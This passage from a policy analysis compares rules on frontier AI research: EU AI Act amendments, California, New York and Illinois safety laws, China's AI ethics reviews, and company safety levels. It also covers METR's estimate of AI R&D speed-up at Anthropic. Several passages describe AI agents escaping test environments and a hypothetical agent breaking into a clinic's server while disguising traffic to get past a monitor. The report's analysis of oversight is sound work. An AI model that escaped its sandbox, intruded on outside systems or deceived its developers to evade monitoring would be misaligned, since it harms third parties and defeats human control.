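The EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The largest change was a delay to the duties for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, these duties start 16 months later than planned for sensitive uses such as hiring, and 12 months later for AI in regulated products.

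The amendments keep the research exemptions. They add a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, but the ban covers marketing these systems, putting them into service and using them. According to the preamble, it should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capabilities. Under the AI Act, a company can therefore legally build a model that can produce such images, and comes under the ban only when it markets the model or puts it into service without adequate safeguards.

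Testers checking a safeguard against child abuse images may have to try to produce such an image, which is a serious crime in many countries. The amended Act allows legitimate testing where national law provides a defence. In a country without such a defence, a tester could be prosecuted for doing what a careful developer should do.

The amendments also make it easier to test systems outside the laboratory. A new provision, *Article 60a* (Future of Life Institute), lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in a further group of regulated products, including vehicles and aircraft. States must first adopt a framework for the tests. More research may therefore take place in real-world conditions, where Article 2(8) gives no protection.

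Schwab and colleagues add that the amendments removed the European Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU. The code is therefore likely to remain voluntary, and a developer that dislikes its commitments on early development can decline to sign.

### California's SB 53

California's law is narrower than the AI Act but more explicit about internal use. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can come under the law before its model is finished.

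The central term is "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives in full. It is a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

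- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Helping with weapons is a form of misuse, and evading control is close to loss of control. The clause on crimes could cover either misuse or loss of control, since a criminal might have started the model or it might have acted unprompted. Because software can't commit a crime, the clause compares the model's conduct with a person's. The law doesn't define "cyberattack" or "meaningful human oversight", so a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could easily disagree about whether an engineer reading the agent's log the next morning counts as oversight.

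The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, which works like the baseline in an estimate of uplift. It sensibly doesn't count information from other AI models of this kind as public, so a developer can't excuse its own model by pointing out that a competitor's gives the same information. This keeps the baseline from rising with every release.

Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how the company reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. These companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every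 three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

SB 53 requires companies to classify their models but lets them define the tiers. The law doesn't define internal use, so it is unclear whether running a safety test counts as internal use. It defines deployment as making a model available to outsiders, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. So a developer that gives outside testers access to an unreleased model doesn't have to publish the report that a public release would require.

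Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or injury
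- a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last kind of incident need not cause harm, but it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. A team that deliberately builds a deceptive model for research on model organisms therefore need not report each successful deception. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that actually cause harm, so a developer can leave many near misses unreported.

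### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the ban with provisions very close to those in California's law. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using the same core template. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so for now California's is the only one of the three in force.

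| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophic risk | As above | Same | Same |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | As in New York |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | As in New York |
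| Filing needed to develop a frontier model | None | Statement renewed every two years | Statement renewed every year |
| Exemption for universities | None | Academic AI research at accredited colleges in the state | None |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

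The filing requirement does little to regulate research, even though a large developer may not develop a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts in the statement, so the state learns who is developing frontier models but not which experiments they run.

New York's university exemption depends on who does the research, not on how dangerous it is. A company experimenting on its own frontier model would have duties under the Act, but a New York university doing the same experiment as academic work would not. Few universities can afford to train such a model, so the exemption probably matters little now.

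The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the more important difference. Auditors will check whether a large developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and internal use, and they can see unredacted documents. In the other two states, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company discloses. Illinois doesn't require developers to publish a framework until 2028, so the first audits won't happen soon.

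### How common such rules are

Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries and territories, leaving out the United States and China because they host the frontier developers. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources and accepted only the original text of each law, guideline, strategy or bill. They used an eight-step test to decide which documents were relevant, then sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibitions and monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded a confirmed absence. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

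The search produced 101 relevant documents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law.

| Kind of provision | Number | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of loss of control | 11 | Five apply before release, all from the EU |
| Assessment of help with weapons of mass destruction | 11 | Six apply before release, five from the EU and one from a voluntary Singaporean framework |
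| Evaluation and verification | 136 | Six are in binding law |
| Prohibitions | 127 | 90 concern uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 27 | Outside the EU, none puts a binding duty on an AI provider |

Rules like California's are rare elsewhere, particularly ones that apply before release. Fewer than a third of the provisions on assessing systemic risk apply at that stage. Only one prohibition concerns weapons of mass destruction, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Most prohibitions target what people do with a system, so authorities usually can't enforce them until somebody has broken them.

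The counts need careful interpretation. The researchers generally counted one provision per section of a document, so a long guideline can add more to the count than a short, strict law. They chose the jurisdictions for variety instead of at random, and built the four areas partly from the EU AI Act, which helps the EU score well. They also left out defence and any duty to report near misses. The abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the detailed findings count one in South Korea.

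### An agent that enters an outside computer

Suppose that a large developer with laboratories in Paris, California, New York and Illinois tests the hacking ability of a frontier model it never intends to release. The test is supposed to stay on practice machines. The model finds a way onto the internet, guesses a password and copies files from a clinic's server. Nobody is hurt, and the clinic spends $200,000 on repairs. Suppose also that all three state laws are fully in force.

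Entering a computer without permission is a crime in France and the United States, but the offence generally requires intent. Engineers who set up the test carelessly have probably not committed it, but an engineer who watched the agent get in and let it continue might have. The clinic could also sue the developer for negligence, and after the OpenAI incidents of 2026, the developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape. If the files contained patient records, data protection law could apply too.

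The AI Act would probably not cover the test. Article 2(8) exempts testing before marketing, but not trials in real-world conditions, and an accidental escape is hardly a planned trial of that kind. That might change if the developer's Paris staff were already using the model for their daily work. On Pistillo's reading, the developer would then have put the model into service, and the duty to report serious incidents could apply if the break-in was serious enough.

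Under SB 53, the agent has evaded its developer's control and arguably carried out a cyberattack. But $200,000 is far below the $1 billion threshold, and no one was killed or injured. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the agent had deceived the developer to undermine its controls, for example by disguising traffic to get past a monitor, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for tests probably wouldn't help, because the test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of the developer. The developer would be the first to judge these questions.

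New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so the result there would be the same, except that the developer would have less time to report. The developer could still face a penalty in any of the three states if it had broken its own safety framework, for instance by skipping a promised check that the test was isolated. In Illinois, an auditor might discover that violation even if nobody had reported the break-in.

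| Law | Does it cover the break-in? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computer crime law | Probably not, without intent | An engineer knowingly letting it continue |
| Negligence law | Probably, if the developer was careless | Good evidence that the isolation was adequate |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Earlier internal use in the EU, on Pistillo's reading |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No duty to report, on these facts | Death or injury, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk |

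If the agent had also shut down the clinic's equipment and a patient had died, the developer would have had to report a loss of control to all three states, but these laws would not have compensated the patient's family. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. All three laws leave other legal duties intact, so the family would have had to bring an ordinary negligence claim. The RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, such as the contractor that built the test environment.

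## Reviewing research projects before they start

The AI laws of the EU and the American states mostly apply to research only when it leads to a model they cover. China classifies the research projects themselves. Its rules require an ethics review before certain AI projects begin, and a second review by outside experts for a few kinds of project.

Ten government bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued the current rules as trial measures on 20 March 2026. GMT8 Press's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* lists all ten, including the ministries of science and education, the internet regulator and the central bank. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has an unofficial English translation.

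The measures build on 2023 rules for all the sciences, which still apply to anything the newer text doesn't cover. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is an English translation of those rules by a research centre at Georgetown University. The centre also translated an August 2025 draft of the AI measures as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). A few changes made after that draft affect which risks reviewers see.

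### Which projects need a review, and who reviews them

The measures cover AI research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Someone therefore has to judge a project's risks before any review. Under the 2023 rules, an organisation's ethics committee writes the method for this first assessment. The rules also require the project leader to apply for a review if the assessment shows the project is in scope, so a team improving a spelling checker, for example, would probably never apply.

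The final text follows the 2023 rules, which make a committee compulsory only for organisations whose research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term they don't define. Geopolitechs' comment that every university, research institute and company developing AI must set up a committee is therefore too broad. The 2025 draft instead required a committee from organisations with "the necessary prerequisites". The final test is better, because a start-up with no money for a committee can still do dangerous work.

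A committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation, and must have expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organisation without a committee, or whose committee isn't able to do the reviews, must use a service centre set up by local or national authorities. Researchers without an employer must do the same. Service centres can also carry out second reviews for the authorities, but the final text, unlike the draft, forbids a centre from doing both reviews of the same project.

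### What reviewers receive and what they look for

An application has three parts. The first is a research plan, which covers the project's aims, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, tests, expected products and expected users. The second is an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring them and dealing with emergencies. The third is a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

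Under the draft, applicants were to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final Chinese text covers only risks from the technology's expected application. A committee can still raise misuse itself, since the list of contents isn't exhaustive. But a team designing a program to find new drugs can now submit a complete application without considering whether someone could use the program to find poisons.

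Reviewers concentrate on six things:

- human well-being, including whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks
- fairness, including the choice of training data and measures against discrimination
- controllability, including whether the system copes with unexpected conditions and whether users can intervene in its basic operation
- transparency about what the system is for, how it works and what could go wrong
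- accountability, including logs that let people trace what happened at each stage
- privacy, which the draft didn't list separately.

Controllability comes closest of these to addressing loss of control, though it concerns users of the eventual system more than researchers who need to stop it during training. None of the six has a threshold or a score, so two committees could easily apply the rules correctly and still reach different decisions on the same project.

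### The four routes

After accepting an application, a committee or service centre chooses a review route based on how likely and severe the risks are and whether there is an emergency. These routes are the closest thing to risk tiers in the measures.

| Route | When it applies | Who reviews | Usual deadline | Longest usual gap between follow-up reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects in scope | At least five committee members from different fields | 30 days | 12 months |
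| Simplified | Risks no greater than those of daily life; small changes to an approved plan that don't worsen the balance of risk and benefit; follow-up reviews of projects without major changes | At least two committee members | 30 days | The committee decides |
| Expert re-examination | Three listed activities | The committee, then an outside panel | 30 days for the committee, then 30 for the panel | 6 months |
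| Emergency | Urgent research, for example during a public emergency | The committee, with specialists in the field | 72 hours | No separate limit |

On the general route, the committee can approve the project, ask for changes and review it again, or reject it. The 2023 rules require two-thirds of the members present to agree, which means four at a meeting of five. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are good, the committee must decide again within seven working days. The 2023 rules allowed appeals but set no time limits.

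On the simplified route, two reviewers can approve a low-risk project quickly, but they can't reject it. If either has doubts, if they disagree, or if they want to reject it, the project moves to the general route.

Expert re-examination starts only after the committee has provisionally approved a project. The organisation then applies to the provincial authorities, although some organisations, such as centrally owned state companies, apply to a national department instead. The expert panel has at least five specialists in the field, as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law, and nobody from the original committee may take part. The panel checks whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of all its members must support the result. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. A listed project could easily wait 60 days, plus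 the time it takes to prepare the second application.

In an emergency, the committee should finish its review within 36 hours if the project needs a second review by a panel. The 2023 rules count the panel's work towards the 72-hour limit, so the panel would also have about 36 hours. The rules forbid using an emergency as an excuse for lower standards.

The routes determine how many people examine a project and how often. Unlike biosafety levels, they do not specify which safeguards it needs, so a Chinese AI team whose project requires expert re-examination has to propose its own precautions.

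Follow-up reviews every six or twelve months are also too infrequent for AI research, since the Hugging Face break-in came only about two months after the first warning signs at OpenAI. The Chinese measures do require project leaders to report changes in risk promptly, and the committee can then suspend or end the project.

### The three activities that need outside experts

The list of activities for expert re-examination classifies research by risk more clearly than any other part of the scheme. The examples in this table are invented.

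| Listed activity | Basis for listing | Clear example | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing systems that join human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions, or life and health | Domain and strength of effect | A brain implant that uses AI to regulate mood | A companion chatbot that people come to depend on |
| Developing models, applications or systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness | Domain and capability | The ranking algorithm for a national news app | A general-purpose chatbot |
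| Developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks | Autonomy and setting together | A program that adjusts hospital ventilators unaided | An agent that attacks practice computers in an isolated test |

Whether a project falls under either of the first two activities depends on its domain. A brain implant would be on the list even if a doctor approved every change it made, and so would a news-ranking model even if editors checked each result. The companion chatbot may not be on the list, because the Chinese term, which CSET translates as "human-computer fusion", suggests a closer connection than conversation. Yet Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives the risk of emotional dependence as one reason for ethics reviews.

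Only the third activity depends on autonomy, and it also requires a setting with a safety or health risk. An agent that does AI research unsupervised for a week is highly autonomous, but it works on a server where nobody's health is at stake, so the committee would have to decide whether the setting involves a safety risk. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a committee could reasonably put a hacking test on the list. It could also reasonably leave the test off because the agent was only supposed to attack practice machines.

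The list omits most of the dangers that American and European schemes put first, including help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, the automation of AI research, and models deliberately made deceptive. It covers dangerous datasets only if they are part of developing a listed system. Projects that fall outside the list may still need an ordinary review if they threaten life or public order, but they don't automatically go to outside experts. Since applicants no longer have to assess misuse, a committee without a weapons specialist might not notice the danger.

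These three activities are nearly identical to the last three on the 2023 list for all sciences. The other four are biological or medical activities, such as creating new species or altering human reproductive cells. The government can revise the AI list whenever it needs to, but in March 2026 it adopted almost the same wording it had used in 2023, when agents could not yet do much unsupervised work.

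A listed project is exempt from expert re-examination if it already needs registration, filing or approval under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and if that process covers ethics. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, says that since 2022 providers of recommendation algorithms that can mobilise society have had to file them and carry out security assessments. The most obvious examples of the second activity could therefore avoid the outside panel. Those older rules apply to services offered to the public, so the main outside check on these projects may come when the product is nearly ready.

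### The pilot programme of 2026

In May 2026 the ministry announced a pilot to work out how the reviews should run. It covered provinces with national pilot zones for AI innovation and application. *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that each province was to nominate one or two cities and that the pilot would run from 1 June to 30 November.

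The participants were supposed to set up committees and service centres, hold at least three expert re-examinations, develop more than five standards and build a database of risk cases. The re-examinations were meant to help the government revise its list of activities. The ministry planned to check progress every month. Regions that did well could expect public recognition and preference in funding.

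On 26 August a vice-minister, Xin Guobin, said that the ministry was organising reviews in several cities, according to Red Star News. No results or list of cities seem to be public yet, which isn't surprising so soon after the end date. Even good results will need some caution, because three re-examinations are too few to show whether panels judge consistently, and a region competing for funding has a reason to report that its reviews went smoothly.

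### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In the United States, ethics boards for research on people mainly protect the participants, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board can therefore approve an experiment that treats its volunteers well, even if the resulting program would be useful for mass surveillance.

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to cover this gap. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *Ethics and society review*. Researchers applying to a large AI grant programme at the university had to submit a short statement describing the risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and how they would address those risks. A panel of academics from several disciplines read the statements and, where necessary, discussed changes with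 the researchers. The programme released a project's funding only after this process was complete.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for further work on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones. The most common concerns were harm to minorities, failure to involve affected people in the research plan, dual use, and who was represented in the data.

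Of the researchers surveyed afterwards, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design (95% interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing to go through it again. This is encouraging for such a light process, but the sample was small and the researchers were judging the effect on themselves. They also knew that future grants might depend on the same review. A change to the design doesn't necessarily reduce risk, and nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had no review.

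Stanford continued the review after its first year and extended it to other grant programmes. The review's main limitation is that it works only where a funder can withhold money, which excludes companies that pay for their own frontier models. The panel also doesn't sort projects into tiers, so the next team can't learn from earlier decisions which precautions to take.

### Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire

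*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes an even lighter form of review, a questionnaire that researchers complete themselves and attach to a paper. The questionnaire concerns existential risk and was designed mainly for research that aims to make AI safer.

Some questions are about how the work would reduce the risk and what might prevent this. For example, researchers consider whether their results depend on strong assumptions, whether the method needs reliable human supervision, and whether competition would discourage developers from using it. Other questions are about the balance between safety and general capabilities. Researchers explain how the work improves safety more than capabilities, then give a counterargument by describing one way it could speed up the development of dangerous systems.

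The balance between safety and capabilities is a useful criterion that the Chinese measures lack. A better method for making models follow instructions might look harmless to an ethics committee, since it is expected to make chatbots more helpful. The questionnaire would prompt the method's inventors to consider whether it also makes agents more capable of harmful tasks. But the answers don't determine a risk class, no one has to check them, and most researchers would complete the form after finishing the work. The questionnaire is also a poor guide to ordinary misuse, such as fraud, which falls well short of existential risk.

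Some later papers, including several by Hendrycks and collaborators, include completed questionnaires in their appendices. No major AI conference seems to require the form, and the people who complete it voluntarily are those who already take the risk seriously.

### Objections to project review

Self-review is probably the most serious weakness of the Chinese scheme. The organisation that wants to do the research decides whether the project is in scope, whether it is on the list and whether to approve it. As safeguards, committees include outsiders, members with a conflict of interest must withdraw, and an independent panel examines the riskiest projects. However, the panel never sees a risky project if the committee fails to recognise it as one. The 2026 US policy on biological research partly deals with this problem by letting an independent board audit researchers' statements. The Chinese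 rules rely more on complaints, annual reports and official supervision. Random audits of projects left off the list would be a cheap improvement.

Some of the criteria are also political. CSET says the reviews are meant to confirm that AI doesn't endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". Mass manipulation is a real danger, and the EU's code of practice also treats it as a systemic risk, but only when it is harmful. The Chinese list covers any system able to mobilise public opinion, whether it spreads lies or helps people organise a lawful protest. A country that copied the scheme would do better to replace this item with one about deception or coercion.

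Researchers may also worry about delay. The ministry says in its explainer that the exemption from expert re-examination reduces the burden on companies, and that small firms will get help with reviews. A sixty-day wait is tolerable for a two-year project but much harder on a team that changes its plans every week, because the simplified route covers only small changes that don't worsen the balance of risk and benefit. Committees could reduce the problem by approving a range of experiments at once, with limits on the model's abilities and access, and requiring a new review only when the team wants to exceed those limits.

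Reviews could still become a matter of filling in forms. The medical ethicist Liu Junrong says in Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that ethics committees vary in competence and that researchers must follow the committees' conditions in substance as well as form. Liu was talking about medicine, where committees have had decades of practice, so new AI committees may well do worse. When China's first national society for science ethics met in November 2026, the economist Jiang Xiaojuan argued that ethical principles are hard to apply because they lack concrete measures, according to Science and Technology Daily.

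The standards from the pilot could help with this if they give committees worked examples and clear boundaries. Stanford's survey is modest evidence that a review can change projects even without such standards, provided the reviewers talk to the researchers and control the funding. There is no comparable evidence yet for the Chinese reviews. Publishing the pilot's case database would be a good start, particularly if it included each project's original plan and the version the committee approved.

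## Safety levels for models in development

A Chinese ethics committee reviews a plan before a model exists, but the large AI developers mostly train a model first, test what it can do, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Their safety levels grade models instead of projects, though the strictest levels restrict training as well as release.

### What follows from a level

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. Most of the companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe how they will protect the weights of a model that reaches one and what they will do before deploying it.

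A threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Developers also use easier tests to get early warning that a model is approaching the threshold. Google DeepMind planned such tests in its first framework, in 2024, to leave a safety buffer between rounds of evaluation.

The size of the buffer depends on how often the developer tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had quadrupled, and it set a sixfold buffer between the warning line and the threshold. A model just below the warning line could have four times the computing power by the next test and still be short of the threshold. This works if ability grows steadily with computing power, but less well when somebody connects the model to better tools, which can add abilities without any training.

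Security of the weights usually comes first, because a thief could run the model without monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Many policies refer to five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. It helps to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At a gigabyte an hour, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about six weeks, which would give the security team time to notice.

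Besides security, the requirements that apply before release are limits on internal use, further testing and, at the highest levels of some scales, a halt to development. Companies describe these much less precisely than they describe security, and the commitment to halt has proved the hardest to keep.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic set out its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023, in a document called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

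| Level in 2023 | Models it covered | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Those with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program | None of note |
| ASL-2 | Those with early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine; Anthropic put its own models here | Ordinary good security, testing and published information about the model |
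| ASL-3 | Those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that can act autonomously to a limited extent | Much stronger security; no release if expert testers find a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The promise to pause was the most important part of the policy, because without it a company could assign a model a high level and carry on as before.

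In October 2024 Anthropic redefined each ASL as a set of safeguards, and a separate list of capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. By 2025 there were two thresholds for weapons and two for AI research. The lower weapons threshold, CBRN-3, covered help for people with basic technical training, and the higher one, CBRN-4, covered help for state programmes. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

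Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (2025) objected that Anthropic had not explained how it defined these thresholds. They quoted the company's admission that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and noted that it shared its list of worrying weapons abilities only with selected organisations.

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model passed the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it did. This was a sensible use of the biosafety rule that uncertainty leads to a higher level. Shortly before, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against some employees who already had access to systems that handle the weights. The change may have been reasonable, but the standard doesn't tightly bind Anthropic if the company can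 edit it just before having to meet it.

The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy went much further and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, it would leave less careful ones to build the most advanced models, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest safeguards are mostly in the second group.

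The ASL-3 safeguards and capability thresholds remain, but there is no longer a series of binding requirements for ASL-4 and above. Instead, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptable, and it lets outsiders review some of these reports. A risk report can cover dangers that don't fit any level, including those from internal use, but the company can also more easily adjust it to fit what it has already decided to do.

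### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) use different scales for similar dangers.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; models that might undermine human control |
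| Grades | High and Critical | One or more "critical capability levels" in each domain |
| Lower threshold for AI research | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Upper threshold for AI research | An agent better than human research scientists, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | AI can do the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost |
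| Duties before release | At High, security against theft, plus safeguards before deployment where misuse is the concern | Security that rises with the threshold; a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Duties during development | At Critical, safeguards while the model is still in development; for self-improvement, a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Early-warning tests; for the AI research thresholds, a written safety case before large-scale internal use too |

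OpenAI used to have four risk grades. It rated GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as low risk for help with weapons, and o1, released that December, as medium. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites this rise as evidence of how fast dangerous abilities were growing. OpenAI has since dropped the two lower grades, and the remaining two have safeguards attached. By late 2025, it was treating GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risk (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations as they happened and acted against accounts that broke its rules.

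Google DeepMind names RAND security levels but doesn't list the measures it will take to reach them, because it expects those measures to change a lot. That's a fair reason to leave a detailed list out of a policy, but without one, outsiders can't check whether a model at a given level has the right protection.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Still, one careless developer could lead several others to lower their standards.

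The largest gap is that developers run the most revealing tests before they know which precautions to take, because they have to test a model to find its level. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 during a test of this kind. Under a better rule, developers would assign every new model a provisional level at the start of training, perhaps one step above its predecessor's, and lower it only after testing.

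*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found that company frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the routes to harm they consider and the thresholds they set. So OpenAI's "High" level has no exact equivalent at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

### Automated AI research as a worked case

Automated AI research is a good test of these schemes because most of the danger arises before release. A model can speed up its developer's research through internal use, even if it is never released to customers.

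Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, whether observed or expected. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible.

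In May, METR (2026) had already found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

METR then got much closer access by working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

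The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the figures below, and Brinsa gives the one from the private report.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
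| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The last figure has two possible explanations. Earlier Anthropic models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Benchmark tasks also have clear answers, so the pace of progress on messier work could be different.

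Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, a speed-up of around 1.7 from AI alone. Anthropic could therefore be over the threshold if it counts all acceleration, but under it if it counts only AI's share.

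Readers can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, and publishing the details might well have been harmful. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement of Anthropic, which controlled what METR could publish.

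In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

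If METR's suspicion about July is right, Anthropic's models were in too low a class for nearly four months, all of it during internal use. A threshold based only on observation could have taken even longer to trigger. Measuring the pace of progress requires several models and months of data, and the faster research has already happened by the time the figure is reliable. Letting expectations count is therefore an improvement, and it's the closest any of the three companies comes to classifying research in advance.

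This rule is weak because outsiders cannot easily show that an expectation is wrong. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could lower its expectation. Anthropic could defend both its "not yet" in the August report and its private estimate of just below two. A better rule would raise the level whenever the threshold falls within the range of plausible estimates. Under that rule, Anthropic would have declared the threshold met by August at the latest.

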